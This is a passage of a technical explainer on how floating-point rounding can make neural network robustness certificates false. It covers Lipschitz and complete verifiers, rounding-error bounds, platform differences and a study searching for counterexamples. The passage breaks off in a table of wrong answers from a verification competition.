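# How much floating-point rounding matters for neural network certificates in practice

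## What does a certificate promise, and how can rounding make it false?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, and computes a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Small changes to an input, often too small for a person to see, can change which score is highest. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. Failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, so researchers also write verifiers, programs that try to prove there are none near a given input x. When the proof succeeds, the verifier issues a certificate stating that every input within a given distance of x gets the same class as x.

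Nearly all of these proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, which have unlimited precision. But computers run the network with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so they have to round. The verifier usually rounds too. A certificate for x is false if the network, as executed on a computer, gives a different class to some input within the certified distance of x.

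### Scores, margins and radii

A margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a competing class. A network that reads handwritten digits has ten classes, so every image has nine margins, all positive unless another class ties with the predicted one. The prediction can change only if some margin drops to zero or below.

A certificate's radius, ε, is a distance, and its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. Under the l∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel. Under the l2 norm, it is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Radii in the two norms therefore can't be compared directly. For example, images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. An l∞ radius of 0.1 allows every pixel to change by 0.1 at once, whereas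 an l2 radius of 0.3 allows one pixel to change by 0.3, or all 784 to change by about 0.011 each.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, give the usual formal statement. Write N(x) for the scores at x and ArgMax for the class with the highest score. The network is robust at x when

for every x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies ArgMax N(x′) = ArgMax N(x).

In terms of margins, a certificate promises that the margin over every competing class stays positive at every point within the radius. Verifiers mostly work with margins. For each one, they compute a certified lower bound, a value that the margin is guaranteed not to fall below anywhere within the radius, and they issue the certificate if every bound is positive. A certificate covers one input at one radius. No network that uses more than one class can be robust everywhere, because some inputs always lie arbitrarily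 close to a boundary between classes.

### How verifiers reach a certificate

Given enough time and exact arithmetic, a complete verifier always settles the question, because it finds the true minimum of the margin. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses a solver that minimises a quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A typical network is mostly linear except for the ReLU, which turns a neuron's value z into y = max(0, z). If z can lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, a variable a that equals either 0 or 1 describes the two cases. The constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l(1 − a) force y = z when a is 1 and y = 0 when a is 0. For one MNIST network at an l∞ radius of 0.1, the method found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and a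 certificate for all the others.

Branch and bound is another way to make a verifier complete. The verifier first finds a lower bound on the margin that is quick to compute. If the bound is not positive, it picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign, splits the problem into positive and negative cases, and bounds each separately. Once it has split every such ReLU, the network is linear on each piece and nothing remains uncertain. But the number of pieces can double with each split, so in practice runs have a time limit. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) made the procedure fast on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its descendant α,β-CROWN, which adds mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, took first place in the field's annual contest this year.

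An incomplete verifier uses a bound that is quick to compute. The simplest kind of bound propagation computes an interval of possible values for every neuron, layer by layer. These intervals don't capture how neurons depend on each other. If two neurons both hold the same value z, somewhere between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts their difference between −2 and 2, although it is always 0. Better methods propagate linear functions instead of intervals and give tighter bounds. With either approach, the computed bound may lie below the true minimum margin. A positive bound still justifies a certificate, but a negative one doesn't show whether the input is robust, so some robust inputs go without certificates. The gap between the true minimum and the computed bound is called the verifier's conservatism, and it is zero for a complete verifier.

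Lipschitz certification is the easiest incomplete method to follow, because it comes down to one inequality. A Lipschitz constant L for a margin is a number such that moving the input by some distance changes the margin by at most L times that distance. If

margin at x > L·ε

for every competing class, then no input within ε can bring a margin down to zero. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, spell out where L comes from. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any vector. A ReLU never moves two points further apart. So L is the product of the spectral norms of all layers but the last, times the length of the difference between the two rows of final-layer weights that produce the two scores.

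Suppose the margin is 2.0, L is 5 and ε is 0.3. The margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the certified lower bound is 0.5. The input passes the check with 0.5 to spare, which is its slack. If the worst input within the radius lowers the margin by only 0.9, the check overestimates the fall by 0.6, which is its conservatism. Some conservatism is typical, because L must bound how fast the margin can change anywhere, even far from x.

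### Why the order of a sum matters

A floating-point number is a fixed-length string of binary digits multiplied by a power of two. The float32 format keeps 24 significant binary digits, float64 53 and float16 11. Float32 is the de facto standard of the main machine learning libraries (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). When the exact result of an addition or multiplication needs more digits than the format has, the computer rounds it to the nearest number that fits.

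The unit roundoff, u, is the largest relative error that one such rounding can cause. It is 2^-24 in float32, or about 6 × 10^-8, and 2^-11 in float16, or about 5 × 10^-4. (Results extremely close to zero are an exception: there the relative error can be larger, although the absolute error is minute.)

Rounding is usually harmless in a single operation, but it can make even a short calculation wrong. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the example (2^24 + 1) − 2^24. Just above 2^24, neighbouring float32 numbers are 2 apart, so 2^24 + 1 falls exactly halfway between two of them and rounds down to 2^24. Subtracting 2^24 then gives 0. Float64 has enough precision to give the correct answer, 1. Float32 also gives 1 if the computer does the subtraction first, as (2^24 − 2^24) + 1. Floating-point addition is non-associative, so grouping the same terms differently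 can change the result.

A network consists largely of long sums of this kind, since every neuron adds up products of weights and inputs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses a standard bound on the error of such a sum. With n products, and leaving aside the exception near zero, the error is at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever order the computer adds them in. For 784 products, that factor is about 5 × 10^-5 in float32 and nearly one half in float16. These are worst cases, and actual errors are often far smaller. But the error scales with the sizes of the individual products, so it can be large relative to the score when large products cancel and leave a small score.

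A network's description seldom specifies the order of the additions. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX, the file format most verifiers read, leaves it open. Parallel processors divide sums among their units, and some software picks the algorithm for a layer while the network is running. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) compared five ways of computing the same convolutional layer, all available through PyTorch, and found that they usually had different error patterns after the first layer. One set of weights can therefore define several slightly different functions.

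### The two places where rounding enters

Rounding affects both the network's execution and the verifier's own computation, and either effect alone can produce a false certificate.

The verifier also rounds, because it is a numerical program. α,β-CROWN calculates in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, and the commercial solver behind the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues works in 64-bit. Tobler and colleagues constructed a toy network for which this rounding produces false certificates. It has one input x and two weights, t and −t, where t is about 1.2 × 10^-38, close to the smallest numbers that float32 can handle. The scores are tx and −tx, so the class flips whenever x changes sign. The true Lipschitz constant L of the margin is 2t, but the float32 certifier that Leino and colleagues had released computed it as 0. L·ε is then 0 for every ε, so any input with a positive margin passes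 the check at any radius, which is wrong even for the network in exact arithmetic.

Tobler and colleagues fixed this side of the problem thoroughly. They wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, made it calculate with exact fractions, and proved its code correct. But the proof assumes that the network also computes exactly. They acknowledge this gap and leave it to future work.

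For each of the three float32 image networks from the original evaluation, Murray then found pairs of inputs x and x′ where the exact certifier certifies x, x′ lies within the certified radius, and the float32 network classifies them differently. The radii were far too small to matter in practice, but the pairs show that a verifier using exact arithmetic can still issue certificates that are false for a network that rounds.

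It is worth working out when this can happen. Call the deviation d(x) the difference between the margin that the network computes in floating point at x and its exact value. Let s be the slack with which x passed the check, and let c be the conservatism of the check for a particular x′, that is, L·ε minus the amount by which the exact margin really falls between x and x′. A little algebra gives

floating-point margin at x′ = s + c + d(x′) − d(x).

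So x′ can get a different class only if d(x) − d(x′) is at least s + c. In the worked example above, the slack is 0.5 and the conservatism is 0.6, so the two rounding errors would have to differ by at least 1.1. A complete verifier has no conservatism, so only the slack covers the rounding, and some inputs pass with almost no slack.

The allowance for rounding has to be a separate term, because making L a little larger is not enough. Murray explains that rounding can move the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are, so the floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant in general.

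### Sound with respect to what?

A verifier is sound if every certificate it issues is true, but a certificate can be true of a network computed one way and false of the same network computed another way. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. Theoretical soundness, or more descriptively real-arithmetic soundness, means that certificates are true of the network computed without any rounding. Practical soundness, or execution soundness, means that they are true of the network as computed in floating point on a stated platform, which includes the number format, order of operations, software library and hardware. A certificate might hold on a laptop's processor and fail on a graphics card.

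Neither kind of soundness implies the other. Tobler and colleagues' certifier is sound in real arithmetic but not in execution. Conversely, an exact margin might fall slightly below zero only at a point that float32 cannot represent. The certificate would then be false in real arithmetic, but the deployed network could never receive the input that violates it.

Most current tools aim only for the real-arithmetic kind of certificate. Murray lists α,β-CROWN and several other leading verifiers as assuming real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Ladner and colleagues, who organised this year's contest, write that many verification algorithms implicitly assume real arithmetic, while the reference program that checks proposed adversarial examples uses finite precision. Whether an example very close to the boundary counts as adversarial can therefore depend on the numerical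 details. The organisers fixed the software versions and the type of processor, so the results are reproducible, but they may not hold on other machines.

A few verifiers account for rounding in the network's execution, but researchers disagree about how far to trust them. Murray considers DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method, sound for floating-point execution. Szász and colleagues argue that such methods can still fail when the order of operations on the deployment machine is unknown or varies between runs.

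### What someone may have had to choose

How worrying a false certificate is depends on whether four factors involved in producing it were ordinary or deliberately chosen.

The input may be an image from a standard test set, or one that somebody adjusted until it was at the edge of what the verifier will certify. The radius may be one commonly used for that kind of data, such as 0.3 in the l2 norm on MNIST, or one picked because the check only just passes there. The weights may come from normal training, or someone may have altered them to make rounding errors grow. The platform may be whatever the user happens to run, or a format, library or machine selected because the network goes wrong on it.

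Jia and Rinard consider one attacker who can only feed inputs to a fixed network, and a stronger one who also supplies the weights and architecture. They consider the stronger attacker realistic too, since a company might accept an outside network because of its certificates. False certificates would be a problem for every user of a verifier if they occurred when all four things were ordinary, but if they require altered weights, they mainly affect people who certify networks they did not train.

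## How large are rounding errors next to the margins that certificates leave?

Let B be the certified lower bound on which a certificate rests. The verifier's own rounding may have put B too high, so let E be the most by which B can exceed the true minimum of the exact margin. Let D be the largest deviation, in either direction, at any input within the radius. Then for every such input x′,

exact margin at x′ ≥ B − E

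floating-point margin at x′ ≥ B − E − D.

A certificate can be false of the network as executed only if B ≤ D + E, because a larger B keeps the floating-point margin positive. With errors of 0.00001, a certificate with B = 0.5 is true, but one with B = 0.000005 might be false.

Murray states the condition for Lipschitz certification in terms of slack and conservatism, and the two versions are consistent. In a Lipschitz check, B is the slack. The check starts from the margin that the network computes at x, which may be too high by D, so E equals D even when the certifier does everything else exactly. A false certificate then needs a slack of at most 2D. Murray's version is sharper because it also counts the extra protection from conservatism, but nobody normally knows how much conservatism there is at the worst x′.

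A complete verifier has no such protection, and its E depends on the solver. Jia and Rinard chose an allowance of 3 × 10^-6 by experiment for numerical error in the mixed-integer verifier they studied. This is far larger than the error of a single float64 operation, about 10^-16, because these solvers accept answers that satisfy the constraints only approximately. A verifier that propagates bounds in float32 adds up as many terms as the network does, so its E is unlikely to be much smaller than D.

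D also has to hold for every order of additions that the platform might use. Where the order varies between runs, Szász and colleagues treat the output for a single input as the set of all values it could take, and D must cover that whole set.

### The error in one sum

The worst-case error of a sum of n products is (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, and that factor is close to n·u when n·u is small. The bound allows for each product being rounded up to n times, once in the multiplication and up to n − 1 times in the additions, with all the errors in the same direction.

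Usually some roundings go up and others go down, so they partly cancel. As in a random walk, n roundings of size u then add up to about √n·u. *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) gives the precise version. If each rounding error averages zero whatever the earlier errors were, the factor stays below about λ√n·u with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−λ²/2). For λ = 4, this probability is more than 99.9%.

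The table applies both estimates to the first layer of two networks, one for MNIST digits (784 inputs) and one for CIFAR-10's small colour photographs (3,072 inputs). It includes bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent much larger and much smaller numbers than float16 but keeps only 8 significant binary digits.

| Format | u | n·u, 784 inputs | √n·u, 784 inputs | n·u, 3,072 inputs | √n·u, 3,072 inputs |
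|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 6.0 × 10^-8 | 4.7 × 10^-5 | 1.7 × 10^-6 | 1.8 × 10^-4 | 3.3 × 10^-6 |
| float16 | 4.9 × 10^-4 | 0.38 | 0.014 | 1.5 | 0.027 |
| bfloat16 | 3.9 × 10^-3 | 3.1 | 0.11 | 12 | 0.22 |

In float32, the worst-case rounding error for an MNIST image is 28 times the typical error, but both are small. In the 16-bit formats, the worst-case bound is close to 1 or above it. A bound above 1 allows an error larger than the combined magnitude of all the products, so it doesn't guarantee that the result has the right sign. The approximation n·u is also too low in this range, since the exact factor for 784 products in bfloat16 is about 20.

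Those worst cases are pessimistic, but low-precision sums can still be badly wrong. If a computer adds up 784 ones in bfloat16, one at a time, the total climbs to 256 and stays there. The next number that bfloat16 can hold is 258, so 256 + 1 falls halfway between the two and rounds down to 256 every time. The correct total, 784, is about three times as large. The typical estimate fails here because every error goes in the same direction. It describes what tends to happen with varied data, so it can't serve as a guarantee.

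For this reason, processors built for machine learning often multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the running total in float32. The product of two float16 or two bfloat16 numbers fits into float32 exactly, so the multiplications add no error (extremely small results aside), and the additions contribute at most about 4.7 × 10^-5 for 784 products. The processor then rounds the finished sum to 16 bits once. The error no longer grows much with n, but this last rounding adds a relative error of up to 5 × 10^-4 in float16 or 4 × 10^-3 in bfloat16 at every layer. Murray leaves the analysis of this mixed arrangement to future work.

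Each factor in the table multiplies the sum of the products' absolute values, which can be much larger than the sum itself. If 784 products have random signs and an average of zero, their absolute values add up to roughly 22 times the typical size of the result, so a worst-case factor of 4.7 × 10^-5 gives a relative error of about one in a thousand. El Arar, Filip and colleagues (2025) show in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* that the error in each of a layer's outputs is proportional to this ratio, multiplied by a similar number for the activation function, such as ReLU. Because the ratio varies widely between neurons, they first compute a whole layer in low precision, then recompute only the neurons where the ratio is large.

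Cancellation can also reduce rounding error. Each addition's rounding error is proportional to the running total, which stays small when positive and negative terms offset each other. Beuzeville and colleagues show that for weights that average zero, the factor is likely to be only about 2.5u, however long the sum. In float32 that would be about 1.5 × 10^-7, roughly 1/300 of the worst case for an MNIST image. They also report that the weights of several well-known trained networks roughly follow a bell curve centered on zero.

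### From one layer to the final scores

Rounding affects a certificate through the error in the final scores, which includes errors from early layers that have passed through all the later ones. Beuzeville and colleagues analyze this with backward error, a standard idea in numerical analysis. They measure how much the weights would have to change for the computed output to be exactly right, rather than how far that output is from the right one. For a ReLU network, each weight would have to change by a relative amount of at most about n·u, where n is the number of inputs to its layer. Other activation functions add a term for their own rounding.

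This amount depends on the width of each layer and doesn't build up with depth. Depth comes in through the network's condition number, which measures how strongly a small relative change in the weights or the input affects the output. To a first approximation,

relative error in the output ≤ condition number × backward error.

The experiments tested the theory on two networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. The networks ran in float32, with float64 standing in for exact arithmetic. The worst-case bounds were far above the measured errors, while the bounds for zero-mean weights were much closer. The convolutional network had about a tenth of the backward error of the fully connected one, since each of its early sums has only a few terms. These shorter sums didn't reduce the output error, which was about the same for both networks because the convolutional network's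 condition number was about ten times larger.

Murray follows the errors forwards, one layer at a time, which gives a bound that holds at every input within the radius. The deviation after a layer is at most

(spectral norm of the layer) × (deviation before it) + (new rounding error in the layer),

with a small correction to the norm for rounding. The new error is about n·u times the size of the layer's input times the spectral norm of the weight matrix with all its minus signs removed. The bound compounds quickly. If seven layers follow the first and each has a spectral norm of 2, the first layer's error could grow 128-fold. That would require the error to point in the most sensitive direction at every layer, which real rounding errors have no particular reason to do.

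Measurements on large networks show much less growth. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how far the results of honest machines differ, to help check whether an outside company had really run the neural network a customer paid for. They ran ResNet-152 (an image classifier), BERT-large (a text classifier) and Qwen3-8B (a language model with 8 billion parameters) in float32 on four types of graphics processor and compared the outputs of every operation. The average difference was typically between 10^-6 and 10^-5, with occasional spikes but no steady rise from the first operation to the last. All three networks rescale their values at regular intervals, which probably limits the growth. For the two text models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds for the same operations.

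### Differences between platforms in float32

Like most published measurements, the figures from Yao and colleagues are differences between machines, because exact arithmetic is slow. If two machines' results differ, at least one is off by at least half the difference. Errors common to both machines don't show up, so the true error can be larger than the difference.

Jia and Rinard plotted the fluctuation in rounding error on a single platform. They took an image that their verifier had certified and changed the pixel with the steepest gradient by up to 10^-6 in either direction. No ReLU input changed sign over that range, so in exact arithmetic the scores would have changed linearly with the pixel value. Instead, the largest change in any score varied irregularly, which could only have been due to rounding. Nearly identical inputs can therefore have quite different deviations, so an estimate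 of D at x alone is not enough to cover the points around it.

One of the five convolution programs compared on the whole MNIST test set uses the Winograd algorithm, which needs fewer multiplications and so runs faster, but makes larger numerical errors. A user who lets the software pick the fastest method may get this one without asking for it.

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, tested how common such differences are by running the same trained image classifiers on the same inputs on 75 hardware configurations, 64 of them without a graphics processor. For one network and input, they found up to 26 different versions of the softmax output, which is the set of probabilities computed from the scores. Ordinary processors always repeated their own results, but they split into 3 to 16 groups with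 different results, depending on the network. The main cause was that chips have different instructions for doing several calculations at once, which affects the order of additions.

Graphics processors were less predictable, and 39 of their 99 outputs varied from run to run. Before the first input, the software times several convolution algorithms on each layer and keeps the fastest, so a brief heavy load on the machine can change which one it picks. One NVIDIA P100 produced four different outputs in 33 runs of the same network on the same data.

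Few of these differences affected the predicted class. In an example from Schlögl and colleagues' slides, two Intel processors gave an image of a shirt a probability of 0.98742348, and an AMD processor gave it 0.98742346. The Intel chips classified another image as a shirt with a probability of 0.50000011, while the AMD chip classified it as a coat with a probability of 0.49999996. That image was almost exactly on the boundary between the two classes, so a tiny deviation changed the predicted class.

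### Float16 and bfloat16 in practice

The 16-bit formats produce differences thousands of times larger. Most of the recent data come from language models, which choose the next token (a word or part of one) by scoring every token. The same comparison between deviation and margin applies to these models, certified or not.

*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compares two common ways of computing attention, the operation by which a language model relates the words of a text to each other. One rounds its intermediate results to the working format, and the other keeps them in float32. The two agreed to within 10^-4 in every score when the working format was float32, but not when it was bfloat16. Rounding all the weights of a 28-layer model to an 8-bit format with only 4 significant binary digits moved the scores by up to about 1.

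*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports an error of about 0.026 per score from low-precision arithmetic in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The final layer, which turns the model's internal state into 32,000 scores, magnified the total error about fivefold. The error inside the network was about the same whether two runs chose the same words or different ones, but the gap between the two highest scores differed by orders of magnitude between these cases.

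Results can differ even when the number format stays the same. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) compares multiplying an input by a matrix on its own and as part of a batch of 16. With random matrices and sums of 512 products, the differences between the two results had a standard deviation of 1.2 × 10^-3 in bfloat16 and 5.3 × 10^-4 in float16. The bfloat16 figure is only about twice the float16 one, even though bfloat16's unit roundoff is eight times larger. A likely reason is that both runs usually round to the same bfloat16 number, so the error they share cancels when the results are subtracted.

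The damage from low precision depends heavily on the network. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that switching DeiT-Tiny, an image classifier, from float32 to bfloat16 changed its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The same switch raised the loss of Pythia-70M, a small language model, from 4.55 to 6.68. Loss here is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so the typical probability fell by a factor of about eight. Storing the weights in bfloat16 but calculating in float32 gave a loss of 4.56, so almost all of the increase came from calculating in bfloat16. The final layer alone caused about four fifths of the increase.

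Even when running totals are kept in float32, the last rounding can be coarse. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/8 apart and float16 numbers 1/64 apart, compared with about 2 millionths in float32. Two scores that differ by less than the spacing can come out equal. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) examines this with two language models, of 4 and 24 billion parameters, that predict from census records whether a person's income is above a threshold. Rounding only the final scores to bfloat16 left 132 records exactly tied for the smaller model and 177 for the larger. Running the models entirely in bfloat16 gave similar totals, 147 and 189. Rounding the final scores to float16 instead left 10 and 26. A tie is a margin of zero, so it violates a certificate's guarantee that the margin stays positive.

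### How large the margins are

Whether D is large depends on the margins, and there is less published data on those. Verification papers usually report how many inputs they certify or the average certified radius, and seldom give the distribution of lower bounds. *CNN-Cert* (2018), for example, gives an average certified l∞ radius of 0.0042 for a seven-layer CIFAR network. Converting that radius to a margin would require knowing how fast the scores change with the input. An average would also hide the inputs that matter most here, those whose lower bound is barely above zero.

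Yao and colleagues provide enough data to estimate the margins of large networks. They simulated an attacker who adds an error of limited size to the output of every operation, choosing each error to push the final scores towards a different class. They tried three limits on the size of the errors: the differences they had measured between machines, the probabilistic bound with λ = 4, and the worst-case bound. For the attacks that failed, they reported how far the margin fell, in absolute terms and as a share of the original margin. Dividing the absolute fall by that share gives the approximate original margins in the table.

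| Network (float32) | Approximate margin | Average fall, errors of measured size | Average fall, probabilistic bound | Average fall, worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.5–2.7 |
| BERT-large | 8–10 | 0.02 | 0.6–0.7 | 8.3–8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18–26 | 0.8–0.9 | 7–8 | 19–21 |

These margins are over classes sampled from the whole range, so the margin over the runner-up will often be much smaller. Yao and colleagues also measured them only at the input itself and did not compute certificates, which have to subtract how far the margin could fall within the radius.

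If the final scores on two machines differ by about 10^-5, as the results of operations inside these networks typically do, the difference is around a millionth of the margin in the table. If errors of the same measured size all pushed in the worst direction, they would remove up to about 4% of the margin. Such errors never changed the predicted class, even when Yao and colleagues tripled the limit. Errors of the largest size float32 permits, coordinated in the same way, changed it in 15% to 59% of the attempts on BERT-large and 6% to 13% of those on Qwen3-8B, depending on the initial margin. So ordinary float32 rounding is tiny next to these margins, though the worst that float32 permits is not. The difference is due to coordination, and nothing in an ordinary computation coordinates rounding errors against the predicted class.

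However, the certificates most at risk are those with much smaller margins than is typical. In a large enough set of inputs, some will have a lower bound just above zero, and the risk depends on how many are within D + E of zero. Suppose that the lower bounds of certified inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 10. One certified input in a million would then be open to a false certificate if D + E were 10^-5, and one in 200 if it were 0.05. The larger value is a reasonable guess at D + E for a margin in low precision, since it is about twice the change in a single TinyLlama score.

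### Murray's ratio

Murray compares rounding with certification directly, on networks that researchers had trained to be certifiable. His certifier subtracts an allowance from the margin for the rounding at x and another for the rounding anywhere within the radius. He divided the average total allowance by the average of L·ε, the amount that the ordinary Lipschitz check subtracts for the change in the input. Both averages run over all test inputs and all competing classes. The ratio was

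- 0.08 on EMNIST-ByClass, a set of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes
- 0.17 on HIGGS-512, a network with layers of 512 neurons that sorts particle-physics data into two classes
- 1.09 on CIFAR-10.

The last figure, a ratio of 1.09 on CIFAR-10, divides a worst-case allowance for rounding by the margin the check requires for the perturbation. Guaranteeing against rounding therefore more than doubles the margin an input needs to pass. The allowance is built from n·u and compounded through the layers, not measured from observed errors. Since the ratio uses neither observed errors nor the slack, it doesn't show that rounding errors are as large as the margins.

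The CIFAR-10 and EMNIST-ByClass networks have the same hidden layers, so network size doesn't explain the difference. Murray traces it to the size of the input relative to the radius ε. Rounding error grows with the input's norm, while L·ε grows with ε. The ratio (norm + ε)/ε is 35 for EMNIST-ByClass, 52 for HIGGS-512 and 207 for CIFAR-10.

A rough calculation for the first layer shows how this works. The layer's rounding error and the change in its input both pass through the same later layers, so the worst-case stretching there cancels out of the ratio. What remains is about

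2 × n·u × (input length ÷ ε),

times a factor of at least 1 for the mixed signs of the weights. Leaving that factor out, the expression comes to 0.003 for EMNIST-ByClass, which has 784 inputs, and 0.076 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. The CIFAR-10 value is about 23 times larger. In the later layers the two networks add up equally many products, so only the lengths and radii differ, and these account for a factor of about 6. Murray's overall ratios differ by a factor of 14, in between.

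The CIFAR-10 network is also weak. It classifies 58% of the test images correctly, and only 36% are both correctly classified and certified, even when the check uses real arithmetic. Tobler and colleagues, who trained it, cite 78.1% for the best CIFAR-10 networks at the same radius, though that figure did not come from a formally verified certifier. The ratio could be quite different for a stronger network.

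Murray's results also show roughly how many inputs have lower bounds near zero. On MNIST, 24 of the 10,000 test images pass the real-arithmetic check but have too little slack to cover the worst-case allowance. On CIFAR-10 the number is 2,722. These certificates may all be true, since the actual errors are probably far below the allowance. If the errors are a hundredth of it, at the cautious end of what Yao and colleagues measured on their text models, and if lower bounds are spread evenly near zero, rounding could threaten about one MNIST image in 40,000 and one CIFAR-10 image in 370. Even then, a certificate would fail only if the Lipschitz check had almost no conservatism for that image, a condition that a complete verifier always meets.

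## Do false certificates appear on ordinary networks and inputs?

In float32, ordinary rounding errors are tiny compared with typical margins, so false certificates should be rare on ordinary networks. Murray tested this on three image classifiers that Tobler and colleagues had trained, one each for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. He looked for false certificates from the same researchers' formally verified certifier. That certifier calculates with exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network itself.

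Each of Murray's counterexamples is a pair of inputs, a certified input x and an input x′ within the certified radius of x, that the float32 network classifies differently. The network rounded every operation separately, as the floating-point standard prescribes. Murray rechecked every pair in exact arithmetic, independently of the program that found it, so a fault in the search could not create a spurious result.

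### Counterexamples at tiny radii

Murray first asked whether any false certificate exists, whatever the input or radius. The search starts from a test image and uses DeepFool, an attack that pushes an image across a nearby boundary between classes, to produce a second image in a different class. It then repeatedly halves the line between the two images, each time keeping the half whose ends are in different classes. After 20 halvings, the ends are about a million times closer together than at the start. Eventually they are so close to the boundary that rounding can determine a point's class.

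The search found counterexamples on all three networks, and Murray stopped after collecting 30 for each. He also ran the search on the same networks in float16 and float64. The last column of the table shows the radii divided by the unit roundoff u.

| Format | u | Radii of the counterexamples | Radius ÷ u |
|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 1.1 × 10^-16 | 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-15 | 0.9 to 45 |
| float32 | 6.0 × 10^-8 | 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 | 0.7 to 34 |
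| float16 | 4.9 × 10^-4 | 4 × 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-3 | 0.8 to 18 |

From float64 to float16, u grows by a factor of about four trillion, and the radii grow with it. This growth is hard to explain by anything other than rounding. A programming error in the certifier, for example, should not depend on the format in which the network runs.

In float32, these false certificates are harmless. Tobler and colleagues evaluated the three networks at l2 radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, the smallest of which is about 70,000 times the largest float32 radius in the table. In an ordinary 8-bit image, each pixel has one of 256 brightness levels, so changing one pixel by one level moves the image by 1/255, or about 0.004. That is about 2,000 times the largest float32 radius, so no two different 8-bit images could form one of these pairs.

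The safety margin is smaller for float16, where the largest radius, 0.009, is more than two brightness levels and only 16 to 33 times smaller than the radii people use.

The networks and their weights were ordinary, but the inputs and radii were not. Each x is still a recognisable image, but the search had placed it almost exactly on a boundary, and the radius was the remaining distance to that boundary.

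### No counterexamples at the usual radii

Murray then tested whether another image can refute the certificate of an ordinary test image at the standard radius, which is closer to what a user would care about. This time x came straight from the test set, and both x and x′ had to be valid 8-bit images. For each certified x, Murray searched for x′ using projected gradient descent (PGD), a common attack that repeatedly changes the image in the direction that lowers the margin fastest and moves it back whenever it leaves the permitted region.

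The search found no false certificates on any of the three networks. It covered roughly 22,000 certificates, judging by Murray's counts for almost identical networks. Because it failed on all of them, it would probably succeed on fewer than one in 7,000 similar images.

That limits how often this search would succeed, not how often certificates are false. Checking every image within the radius of 0.3 is infeasible. Changing each pixel of an MNIST image by up to two brightness levels moves the image by at most 0.22, and these changes alone produce at least 3^784 different images, a number with 375 digits.

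PGD is also poorly suited to finding rounding errors. It can find inputs where the margin is low, but finding a large rounding error there takes luck. Jia and Rinard's measurements showed that the deviation jumps about irregularly between nearly identical inputs, so the gradient doesn't indicate where it is largest. PGD did find counterexamples after Murray altered the networks' weights to magnify rounding, so it probably would have found some on the original networks if large rounding errors were common there.

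The result also agrees with the earlier rough estimate that rounding could threaten about one in 370 CIFAR-10 images and one in 40,000 MNIST images, even without counting the protection that conservatism provides.

Murray concludes that a certifier that assumes real arithmetic is sound "in this practical sense" for these networks, inputs and radii. He means that the rounding errors are very small and most test images pass the check comfortably. The certifier doesn't measure the rounding errors, so it would issue the same certificates for a network with enormous errors, as long as the weights gave the same Lipschitz constants and the network computed similar margins for the test images.

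So the finding may not extend to other cases. Some data, such as the particle-physics measurements in HIGGS, have no grid of permitted values, and many networks run in 16-bit formats or on hardware that adds in a different order. The biggest gap is complete verifiers, which have no conservatism to absorb rounding errors. Murray notes that other researchers had already obtained false certificates from them.

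### Wrong answers in verification competitions

The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, is the largest public record of how complete verifiers and other tools perform in regular use. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a set of permitted inputs and a definition of a violation. A tool answers "sat" if it finds a violating input and "unsat" if it proves that none exists, so an "unsat" answer to a robustness problem is a certificate.

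Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for an incorrect one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If tools disagree, the one that answered "sat" has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers run through a reference program. A false "unsat" therefore goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Since the reference program uses floating point, a counterexample that exists only because of rounding would count, but a tool would first have to find it.

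Ladner and colleagues list eight of this year's 13 tools as having given incorrect answers in the main part of the contest.

| Tool | Penalties | Benchmarks | Explanation from the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | almost all it entered | a bug corrupted its counterexamples |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench | none stated |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on others | none stated |
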